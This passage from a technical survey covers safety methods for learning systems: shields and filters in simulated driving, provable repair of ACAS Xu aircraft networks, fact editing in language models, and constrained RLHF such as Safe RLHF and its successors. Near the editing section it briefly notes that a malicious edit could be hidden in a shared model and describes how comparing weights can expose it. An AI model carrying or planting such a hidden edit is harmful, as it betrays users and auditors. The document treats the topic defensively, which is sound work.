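The researchers tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task, the car drove to a goal past four pillars. In the other, it had to circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. Both filters could hand control to a fallback policy trained to avoid collisions. One filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop.

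Over five repetitions of each task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The filter based on estimates allowed some, but fewer than either CPO or an unfiltered version of the same learning algorithm. The filtered cars' final rewards were at least as high as the others'. On the circling task, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time running into the wall.

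These results fit the theorem but don't test it exactly, because neither filter was shown to be perfect. The zero also covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps, and not the 2 million simulated steps for which the researchers had already trained the fallback policy. They did not compare the filters with Lagrangian training, which raises a penalty until the average cost meets a limit.

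### Comparisons with Lagrangian training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in a simulated city. The agent has to reach a destination without entering a square that a pedestrian occupies. During school hours, pedestrians block the shortest route. The larger of two maps also has a forbidden military zone.

A shield that checks only one step ahead may react too late. Ascari and colleagues therefore let the agent choose whole manoeuvres, such as "go up to the next intersection", and train a neural network to estimate the probability that each manoeuvre will be safe from start to finish. The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing a manoeuvre by this estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policy is split evenly between two manoeuvres that are 90% and 10% likely to be safe,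 the shielded agent chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, so it takes the dangerous one less often but still takes it sometimes.

When the network learned alongside the policy, the agent had 83% fewer violations during training than a Lagrangian agent on the large map and 80% fewer on the small map, where the agent sometimes keeps sliding in its previous direction. A network trained beforehand brought violations close to zero on the large map and cut them by 99% on the small one, but it had extra experience to learn from. All of these agents learned to reach the destination. Training the network alongside the policy took about 36% longer than Lagrangian training on the large map and 73% longer on the small one.

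A comparison like this is only as good as the tuning of the weaker method. Ascari and colleagues tried 16 combinations of cost limit and multiplier step size, with three repetitions each. These are the large-map results for a cost limit of zero:

| Multiplier step size | Return at the end of training | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
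| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

A return of about 0.6 means the agent reliably reached the destination, and a return of 0 means it never did. With a larger step size, the penalty rose so fast that the agent stopped completing the task, which largely explains why it had fewer violations. Only 6 of the 16 combinations worked reliably on the large map. Depending on which combination a researcher chose, the Lagrangian agent could have looked either useless or fairly safe.

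Ascari and colleagues chose the combination that solved the task with the fewest violations. The six successful combinations had 773 to 864 violations, so better tuning within this range would not have closed a gap of 83%. Tuning made little difference on the small map, where every combination solved the task with 77 to 95 violations.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) tests a related idea called CALF-Wrapper, which switches between a learned policy and a hand-designed controller that is slow but certain to reach the goal eventually. The learned policy acts when its estimate of future reward exceeds the previous record by a set amount, and also at random with a probability that fades over time. Because the estimate has an upper bound, it can exceed its record by that amount only a limited number of times. The random choices also stop eventually,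 so the hand-designed controller takes over for good and reaches the goal.

The researchers compared the wrapper with Lagrangian agents that were constrained to reach the goal more than 95% of the time. They tested agents from three stages of training on four simulated tasks. In the setting they recommend, the wrapper reached the goal in every test at every stage. The Lagrangian agents' success rates on the four tasks were 0%, 97%, 1% and 79% at the weakest stage, and between 99% and 100% at the strongest. At the strongest stage, the wrapper also earned a higher average reward on all four tasks, although the confidence intervals overlapped for the task of swinging up a pole on a cart.

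The comparison favored the wrapper, because it started with a controller that could already reach the goal every time. Even at the strongest stage, that controller supplied between 56% and 85% of the actions. With a weak learned policy, the wrapper could do worse than the controller alone. On an underwater navigation task, it scored −1,889, while the controller scored −660. The wrapper's performance also depends on its settings, and its success rate at balancing a pendulum fell to 2% with the most permissive setting and a weak policy. Malaniya and colleagues stress that they measured whether the system reached its goal, and that the wrapper does nothing to prevent collisions on the way.

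The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts without a full model of how the system moves and learns one from experience. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty range with each prediction. The shield allows an action only if a simple backup controller could then very probably return the system to a known safe region without breaking a constraint on the way.

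The risks accepted at each step add up, so limiting each one limits the risk for the whole run. For example, to keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, the shield can accept a risk of 0.001% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli report that, on simulated control tasks, their method violated no constraints and earned higher rewards than various other safe-learning methods.

### What the engineers have to supply

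A shield depends on the accuracy of its model. The Snake shield calculates risks from the probability that the opponent will take each corridor, so those risks would be wrong for an opponent with different habits. Some shields need less information. Carr and colleagues prove that if the rule only forbids certain states, the model doesn't need correct probabilities. For the guarantee to hold, the model must include every change of state that can happen, but it may also include changes that can't.

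A shield that learns its model from experience still needs prior knowledge. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield needs a backup controller from the start, and a region where that controller is certain to keep the system safe. Its guarantee also depends on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. The simulation-based filter for the car needs an accurate simulator. It also relies on a parked car being safe, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of parking.

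The calculation also has to finish in time. Könighofer and colleagues cannot guarantee this for the Snake method, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait. They also warn that a short look-ahead can let an agent enter a position where every move is dangerous.

An auditor can inspect the rule, the model and the threshold without understanding the neural network that proposes the actions. But tests with the shield on reveal little about that network. The four Snake agents' win counts differed by at most 19 with the shield and by up to 172 without it.

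Above all, someone must be able to state the rule in advance. "The head must not touch a snake's body" is easy to express in logic. The rule for the simulated city covers only pedestrians and the military zone, so the shield would not stop the agent from entering squares with other hazards. Harmful chatbot answers are much harder to define, and developers mostly use trained classifiers to detect them.

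## Repairing and editing a trained network

A repair changes the network's own weights, unlike a shield. If the network is small and the rules it must follow are written precisely, engineers can prove that the repair worked. Developers use very similar arithmetic to edit facts in language models, but they have to run tests to find out whether the edit worked and what else it changed.

### Aircraft networks with written rules

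ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles describing their positions and headings, and both speeds, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original system looks up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Its designers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft come too close in height. Each network has about 13,000 parameters.

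The networks only approximate the table, so they can give dangerous advice for some inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a program that can prove whether a network has a given property, and tested it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz et al., 2021) expresses it as bounds on the inputs: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Within those bounds, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Another property, which *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) uses as an example, requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst of the five scores when the intruder is far away and much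 slower.

Of the 45 networks, 36 broke at least one property that applied to them.

These rules mostly forbid bad advice without defining good advice. A network that always advised a weak left turn would obey the rule about oncoming aircraft but be useless. A repair therefore has to satisfy the rule and keep what the network already does well.

### The smallest change that satisfies a rule

Take a network with a single layer and one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. On the input (1, 2) it gives 3, but the rule allows at most 2. The repaired weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 2, and the aim is to move them as short a distance as possible. The shortest route follows the direction of the input itself. The output is 1 too high, and the squared length of the input is 1² + 2² = 5, so the repair subtracts a fifth of the input from the weights:

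(1, 1) − (1/5)(1, 2) = (0.8, 0.6)

The output on (1, 2) is now 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, as required.

The repair also affects inputs the rule doesn't cover. On (2, 1), the output falls from 3 to 2.2, which could be an improvement or a new mistake, depending on the right answer. On (2, −1), the output stays at 1 because the effects of the two weight changes cancel out.

The side effects depend on how one measures "smallest". *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) minimises either the sum of the changes to the weights or the largest single change. Minimising the sum in this example gives the weights (1, 0.5), which again produce an output of 2 on (1, 2) but raise the output on (2, −1) from 1 to 1.5.

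A rule can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every point on the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The output of a single layer changes at a constant rate along a line, so it is highest at one of the ends, and enforcing the rule at both ends is enough. The shortest repair then changes the weights to (2/3, 2/3), which gives exactly 2 along the whole line. It also lowers the output on (2, −1) to 2/3, which the narrower repair did not change.

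### Repairing a network with many layers

Most neurons in a network like ACAS Xu pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. As long as the same neurons stay on, the whole network behaves like the single layer above. But changing a weight also changes which neurons are on, which makes an exact search for a repair too slow to be practical, even for one layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by making two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the old weights and only determines which neurons are on. The second copy calculates the output, and the repair changes one layer of it. The output then depends linearly on the changes, so a standard solver can find the smallest repair of that layer or prove that none exists. To apply a rule to a whole region of inputs, the algorithm cuts the region into pieces within which the same neurons are on, and enforces the rule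 at every corner of every piece.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on an ACAS Xu network that broke a property requiring either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in certain situations. These situations form a five-dimensional region, but the method for finding the pieces could handle only two dimensions at this size, so they repaired ten flat slices through the region. The repair took 21.2 seconds and changed only the last layer, because no other layer could be repaired on its own. Outside the slices, it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known failures and spoiled none of 5,466 correct answers.

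Ordinary fine-tuning spoiled 650 of those correct answers. After 78 minutes it still got 181 of its training points wrong, compared with 3 for the faulty network. A gentler version that trained one layer and stopped early spoiled fewer than 1% of the correct answers. When applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all the known failures, but it still got between 10 and 50 of its training points wrong. Careful fine-tuning can therefore match repair on average, and repair's main advantage is that it leaves no failures within the slices.

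In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) extended the guarantee to full five-dimensional regions of the same ACAS Xu network. Their method needs only one copy of the network. It adds constraints that fix which neurons are on, so the network is linear across each piece and checking the corners is again enough to check the whole piece. These constraints are stricter than the rule, but they keep the calculation fast.

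In a first test, Tao and colleagues repaired the network on 24 small boxes of inputs that contained violations of five properties. The repair took 56 seconds and corrected all 169,625 known violations outside the boxes, but it created new ones at roughly 1.7 million (0.60%) of the about 284 million points that had been fine before. In a second test, they divided all the inputs to which the five properties apply into 27,600 pieces and repaired them together. After 102 seconds, the network provably satisfied all five properties everywhere. Tao and colleagues give no accuracy figure for this repair, so it is unclear how much good advice it changed.

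Changing even a single weight can affect a network's output everywhere, so *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) instead confines each repair to the area around the faulty input. This protects the rest of the network's behaviour but can make the network enormous. When Tao and colleagues used this method to repair 500 points in a classifier of handwritten digits, the network grew from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million.

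### Training the same networks to obey the rules

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) puts the properties into the training objective instead. It calculates with ranges of inputs. If v lies between 0 and 5 and θ between 0.5 and 2.5, then v − θ must lie between −2.5 and 4.5. Carrying such ranges through every layer gives a range that must contain every possible output. The method measures how far the worst output in that range is from obeying the rule, and training reduces this distance along with the ordinary error. If the distance reaches zero, the network provably obeys the rule.

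The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so a network can look unsafe when it isn't. ART therefore keeps splitting the inputs into smaller boxes, starting with those that look worst. With splitting, all 45 networks were provably safe after an average of 69 seconds of training each, compared with 42 networks without it. Lin and colleagues also tried training networks on examples of their own violations, without calculating ranges, but this failed to enforce the properties in most of the eight networks they tested.

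The trained networks agreed with the original ones on about 96% of test inputs. Agreement is a proxy for accuracy here because the original training data is not public. Some disagreement is desirable where the original network gave unsafe advice, but agreement was also about 96% for the nine networks that already obeyed every rule and needed no change.

Leino and colleagues found slightly lower agreement for ART, about 94%, and compared it with a layer that they attached to the finished networks. Whenever the five scores break a rule, this layer reorders them, and it keeps the network's first choice if the rules permit it. This is a shield in all but name. It guaranteed nine of the ten properties and agreed with the original networks on every test input. (The tenth sets a limit on a score, and the layer works only with the order of the scores.)

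| Method | What it guarantees | Effect on other advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, Sotoudeh and Thakur | One property on ten slices, one network | None of 5,466 correct answers spoiled | 21 seconds |
| Repair of 24 boxes, Tao and colleagues | Five properties within the boxes, one network | New violations at 0.60% of points | 56 seconds |
| Repair of all relevant inputs, Tao and colleagues | Five properties everywhere, one network | No accuracy figure | 102 seconds |
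| Training, Lin and colleagues | Every property that applies, 45 networks | About 94–96% agreement with the originals | 69 seconds per network |
| Correcting layer, Leino and colleagues | Nine of the ten properties, 45 networks | 100% agreement with the originals | 0.26 milliseconds per decision |

The table doesn't show whether repair or training is better, because the researchers used different computers and measured side effects in different ways. ART also started from the existing weights where it could, so it was partly a correction of trained networks and partly a constraint built in from the beginning. It doesn't always guarantee every property. On a task about predicting car collisions, it raised the number of guaranteed properties from 328 to 481 out of 500, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%. Leino and colleagues' layer guaranteed all 500 with no loss of accuracy.

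Engineers are still looking for other ways to get such networks certified. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that keeps part of the old lookup table. The hybrid checks whether a stored entry covers the current situation and uses the network only if none does.

### Editing a fact in a language model

Provable repair requires a rule that engineers can write as bounds on a few numbers. Each extra input dimension doubles the number of corners of a box. Tao and colleagues needed over three and a half hours for a box that varied only 16 pixels of an image. They also repaired individual images in a small digit classifier that used GELU, a smooth type of neuron used in language models such as GPT-3. Repairing one image lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 0.05 percentage points, but repairing 100 lowered it by 42 points.

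Researchers who edit language models keep the idea of a small, calculated weight change and give up the proof. ROME, short for rank-one model editing, treats one weight matrix W inside the model as a store of facts. The matrix receives a vector k that represents a subject, say the name of a company, and returns a vector v with information about it, such as who runs the company. To update the fact, ROME finds a new vector v* that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes the matrix so that the subject's vector k* leads to v*:

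W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

C is a matrix that records which vectors are common in ordinary text. If C is ignored (set to the identity matrix), the formula turns (1, 1) into (0.8, 0.6) in the worked example. Including C steers the change away from directions common in ordinary text, so ROME minimises the expected disturbance to other facts instead of the size of the weight change. The change is called rank-one because it is the product of one column and one row. MEMIT, a later method, makes thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several layers, so it has to compromise between the edits.

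The formula guarantees only that this one matrix turns k* into v*. A differently worded question may produce a vector other than k*, and later layers may process v* in unexpected ways. Nobody can express "every way of asking who runs the company" as bounds on numbers. Researchers therefore test the edited model with the original question, several paraphrases, and questions about related facts that should not have changed.

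Editing can also fail more often as the number of edits grows. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) made up to 10,000 edits to several older language models. On GPT-2 XL, the success rate of the editing method MEMIT fell from 80% with 100 edits to 63% with 10,000. On the larger GPT-J, it fell only from 99% to 97%.

### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on data unrelated to the edits, mainly tests of common sense. Most models lost some of their edits, but the number varied widely. After 100 MEMIT edits, full fine-tuning left the edit success rate almost unchanged on GPT-J, at 98%, but reduced it from 86% to 23% on Llama 2. In a few cases the success rate rose slightly.

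AlphaEdit, a newer method, was more fragile than MEMIT. It limits side effects by making changes only in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. After 1,000 such edits to Llama 2, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA cut the edits' success rate from 93% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without making the model any worse at its new task, so the restriction that limits an edit's side effects may also make the edit easier to erase.

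*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that facts inserted into GPT-2 XL with the editing methods ROME and MEMIT were among the most likely to disappear in later fine-tuning, while knowledge from pretraining stayed fairly stable whether or not the model had been edited first. This supports the argument for building constraints in early, at least for single facts in one small model. Refusal training may wear off differently, because it teaches a model what to decline rather than facts.

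A developer who corrects a fact by editing should therefore test the correction after each round of fine-tuning, and may have to repeat the edit. Fine-tuning may also remove a false fact that somebody has edited into a model, but Cheng and colleagues' results are too uneven for a developer to count on that.

### Removing a concept or keeping it separate from the start

Deleting a concept is harder than changing a fact, and unlearning a whole subject is harder still. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares removing concepts from a finished image generator with isolating them during pretraining. Deleting every picture of a gun from the training data would also delete what a model could learn from those pictures about light, camera angles and how objects rest on surfaces. The paper's model therefore learns from all the pictures but stores different parts of what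 it learns in different places.

A separate AI model splits each training caption in two. For example, "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle" and "A dark object resting on sand". The first part goes to a branch of the network reserved for restricted concepts, and the second goes to a shared branch. After training, the developer detaches the restricted branch. In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, thick strokes appeared in training only in the restricted digits 5 to 9. With the restricted branch removed, the network could draw thick versions of 0 to 4 and did not draw 5 to 9.

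In their main test, Sundara Rajan and colleagues treated 131 classes of dogs and related animals in the ImageNet picture collection as permitted and the other 869 classes as restricted. They compared their model with one trained on everything, one trained only on permitted pictures, and several methods that suppress concepts in the fully trained model. The table includes UCE, which edits the model's weights and had the best overall balance of the suppression methods.

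| Model | Permitted subject appears when requested | Restricted subject appears when requested | Image quality (FID, lower is better) | Match to the full prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 82% | 67% | 7.92 | 0.68 |
| Trained on permitted pictures only | 80% | 2% | 10.72 | 0.48 |
| Trained on everything, then edited with UCE | 79% | 7% | 12.43 | 0.31 |
| Restricted concepts isolated in pretraining | 81% | 0% | 8.35 | 0.63 |

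The edited model could still draw the right dog most of the time, but its pictures were less realistic and often missed the rest of the prompt. Two other editing methods left 24% and 30% of restricted subjects in place. In this case, editing hundreds of concepts out of the model harmed its general ability more than leaving them out of its training.

But UCE and the isolated branches differ in much more than timing. A fairer test of timing added the branches to a model that had already learned everything, then retrained it on all the data. On a newer type of generator, this late version suppressed requested restricted subjects as completely as the version that had the branches from the start. It drew the permitted subject in 86% of cases, against 91% for the early version. On a looser measure, how much of the variety of real restricted pictures a model can still produce, the late version scored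 0.54 and the early one 0.22. Building the separation in early was better, but by much less than the comparison with UCE suggests.

The advantage also shrank on CC12M, a larger and messier collection. In the experiment by Sundara Rajan and colleagues, the 11 restricted categories, which included weapons and copyrighted characters, appeared in about 38% of the pictures. When asked for something restricted, the model trained on everything produced it 56% of the time, the model with isolated branches 13%, and the model trained only on permitted pictures 6%. On a test of how well models follow permitted prompts, they scored 84.2, 82.3 and 79.3, respectively. Isolation thus recovered about 60% of the quality lost through filtering, but it let through more than twice as many restricted images as filtering did.

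Sundara Rajan and colleagues say this works only for concepts the developer knows about in advance, and they recommend keeping safeguards at deployment as well. If the developer adds a restriction after pretraining, they still need methods that act on the finished model. A developer who publishes the model can leave the restricted branch out of the download, so users have nothing to switch back on. Users could still try to teach the model the missing concepts by fine-tuning it, and the scores above don't measure how long that would take.

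### What an auditor can check

An outsider who has an ACAS Xu network and its written properties can run a verification program without knowing whether the developer repaired the network, trained it to obey the rules or was simply lucky. This is a great advantage over the cost limits used for simulated robots, which leave no visible trace in the finished policy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses these networks as a test, with 186 checks and a limit of just under two minutes for each. The first checks of this kind took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. An auditor can now attempt the full set in six hours and repeat it whenever the weights change.

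A record of the weight change helps the auditor assess behaviour that the properties don't cover. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a patch must be small enough that the rest of the safety case still holds. If the record shows that only the last layer changed, the auditor knows that the earlier layers compute the same values as before. But a small change in weights can still alter the output on many inputs, as in the worked example, so the auditor should also repeat the old tests. The weights in the aircraft may also differ from those in the record. Repair tools often calculate precise values and then round them, and a proof for the precise values doesn't automatically cover the rounded ones.

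Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, so a network could obey all of them and still guide an aircraft into a collision over a series of turns. Proofs about whole encounters exist for simpler, open-source systems related to ACAS Xu, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

An auditor has no property to verify in an edited language model but can still learn something from the weights. A single ROME edit changes one matrix, and the difference between the old and new versions has the row-and-column form of the formula above. An auditor with both versions can therefore confirm that the developer made the disclosed edit and no other. This check is useful because, as Cheng and colleagues warn, someone could hide a malicious edit in a model that others then build on. The auditor still has to ask the model questions to find out how the edit affects its answers.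 Once someone has fine-tuned all the weights, comparing versions no longer isolates the edit because it is mixed in with every other change.

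## Training a language model to be helpful within a limit on harm

Nobody has a formula for what makes an answer to a user's question harmful, as engineers do for the advice an aircraft network must not give. Developers can instead collect human judgements of harm, train a model to predict them, and use constrained training to keep the predicted harm below a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. The method sharply reduced harmful answers from an early chatbot, but its effectiveness depends on how accurately the prediction model measures harm.

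### Separate judgements of help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed plan is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Two people who agree on that might still pick different answers because they weigh helpfulness and harm differently.

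Dai and colleagues asked 70 annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The annotators marked each answer as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and misinformation. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

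The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, which takes a request x and an answer and returns a score. It assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under this formula, a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

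Dai and colleagues train a cost model C on the harm rankings in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful answers. But the rankings determine only the differences between scores, since adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. They therefore also train the cost model on the safe and harmful marks, which push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

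### A limit instead of a fixed weight

Fine-tuning then searches for the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost is at most 0 in the first round of training, or −3 in later rounds. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. As with the simulated robots, a Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily harm counts against reward.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter rule. An average is an even weaker safeguard here than it was for the robots, because a chatbot's costs can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −5 each and one harmful answer with a cost of 20 have an average cost of −2.5, which is within a limit of 0.

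The simpler alternative is to maximise a single score, R − νC, with the weight ν fixed in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but improved them less than Safe RLHF did.

At any point in training, Safe RLHF also maximises a weighted score, with λ in place of ν. But the engineers choose how much harm to allow, and training finds the weight. Choosing a limit is easier than guessing the weight, which depends on the scales of both scores and may need to change as the model becomes safer.

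### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but still gave many harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they generated several answers per request, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the chatbot under the limit on harm. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added to their set of requests the ones that exposed its weaknesses.

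On the test requests, people judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, Beaver-v3. Human judges also rated Beaver-v3 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness on Elo, the rating system used in chess. At these ratings, people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

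The model therefore became both safer and more helpful. But Alpaca had no previous training on human preferences, so ordinary RLHF would probably have made it more helpful too. Measuring how much the limit reduced capability would require comparing Beaver-v3 with a model trained the same way for helpfulness alone. The test requests included a held-out tenth of the researchers' own attacks from each round, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. Each conversation was a single request and answer.

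### Stricter limits

A model can appear to meet a limit on average cost because the sampled answers happened to be mild. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, it adds a safety margin to the measured average cost. Afterwards, it tests the model on requests it has set aside and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

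U = mean + t · s/√m

Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the confidence required. If U is over the limit, the method returns no model. For example, suppose the mean cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and the limit is 0. At 90% confidence, U is about −0.1 with 4,000 answers, so the model passes. With only 400 answers, U is about 0.12 and the method returns no model.

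HC-RLHF never returned a model over the harm limit in 30 repetitions on the smallest of three models, with a permitted failure rate of 10%. That supports the guarantee, since a method that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row. But every model passed the final check, so the experiment doesn't show whether the check would reject a model over the limit. When GPT-4 compared a larger model's answers to 100 new requests, it rated HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and safer in 46% and less safe in 29%.

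Even a more certain average can hide the worst answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAD, which limits the whole distribution of harm scores. It sorts the scores of the new model's answers and the starting model's answers from lowest to highest, then compares the two lists rank by rank. The total improvement must reach a set amount, and developers can give more weight to the ranks with the worst answers.

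The researchers trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and used the cost model to count safe answers:

| Version | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weight on every rank | 92% |
| RAD, nearly all weight around one rank | 88% |
| RAD, weight rising towards the worst answers (four versions) | 94–96% |
| RAD, weight only on the worst answers | 97% |

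The version in the last row had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but gave fewer harmful answers, so a model with a higher average cost can be less often harmful. It also scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged it safer than Safe RLHF in 29% of cases and less safe in 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. RAD's constraint adds up the improvements across ranks without subtracting the losses at ranks that got worse, so it guarantees a lower overall risk only if no rank gets worse.

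### A fixed penalty and a smaller memory bill

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the limit. The training objective becomes

J_R − λ · max(J_C − d, 0),

where J_R is the average reward, J_C the average cost and d the limit.

The robot with a fast route and a slow one shows why this can work. With an ordinary fixed weight, its best policy was to take one route every time, unless the weight was exactly 4. If the penalty applies only to an average cost above 0.25, any λ above 4 makes it best to take the fast route exactly a quarter of the time. The engineers don't have to find an exact value for λ, and λ doesn't swing.

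If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy can exceed the limit by at most R_max/λ, because the penalty for any larger excess would outweigh the greatest possible gain in reward. But Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment instead of from such a bound, and training a neural network doesn't always find the best policy. Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 requests. Counting ties as half a win, it won 54% of the comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. It also had a new cost model, so these figures don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

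Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, aim to use less memory than Safe RLHF, which requires training a reward model, a cost model and the chatbot. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward is based on how much training changes the model's likelihood of giving it. They train one model with DPO on helpfulness choices, then use its implied rewards to train a second model on harm choices.

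Most of Du and colleagues' experiments needed only one graphics processor. Their results were worse than Beaver-v3's on Safe RLHF's own test set but better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the answers in both tests, which may have favoured Beaver-v3. Du and colleagues also prove bounds on the lost reward and the excess cost, but these are loose if people have compared too few of the possible answers. Most versions used a fixed λ. The version that adjusted λ during training did better, but it needed a cost model from Safe RLHF to measure the harm.

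### Choosing among a frozen model's answers

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same trade-off without changing the chatbot's weights. In the most successful version of the paper's method, LARA, the chatbot writes 20 answers to each request, and the user receives the one with the highest R − λC.

To set λ, the researchers generated 20 answers to each of 2,000 requests. In theory, a higher λ never raises the average cost, so a simple search finds the lowest value that meets the limit. They then chose a slightly higher value as a safety margin, which took about two minutes of calculation. These are the results for different limits on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

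| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | No solution | – |

LARA can only choose from the answers the frozen model writes, so no penalty on harm is large enough to reach −5. If all 20 answers are harmful, the user gets a harmful one. Fine-tuning can go further because it makes the model more likely to write safe answers.

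Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,024 test requests, both when reward and cost models scored the answers and when GPT-4o-mini did. LARA came close to SafeDPO, which also trains the limit into the model but takes less compute than Safe RLHF. The reward and cost models scored LARA's answers as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods about equally.

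However, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of LARA hardly changed when the researchers set λ to zero or raised it well above the chosen value. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two were strongly correlated. It is also possible that a higher λ mostly selects answers that the cost model scores as less harmful but that are not much safer. Human ratings could help settle this.

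LARA avoids the fine-tuning run, for which Safe RLHF used four high-end graphics processors, but it still needs trained reward and cost models. It also writes 20 answers and calculates 40 scores for every request, while a fine-tuned model writes one answer. LARA therefore makes most sense for a service with few users. It also makes sense when rules change often, because a new limit only requires a new λ. For a busy service, training the limit into the model is probably cheaper. Anyone with the chatbot's weights can also run it without LARA.

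### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods limit predicted harm. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or harmful. In the next two rounds, which included the researchers' attacks, its accuracy was 85% and then 86%.

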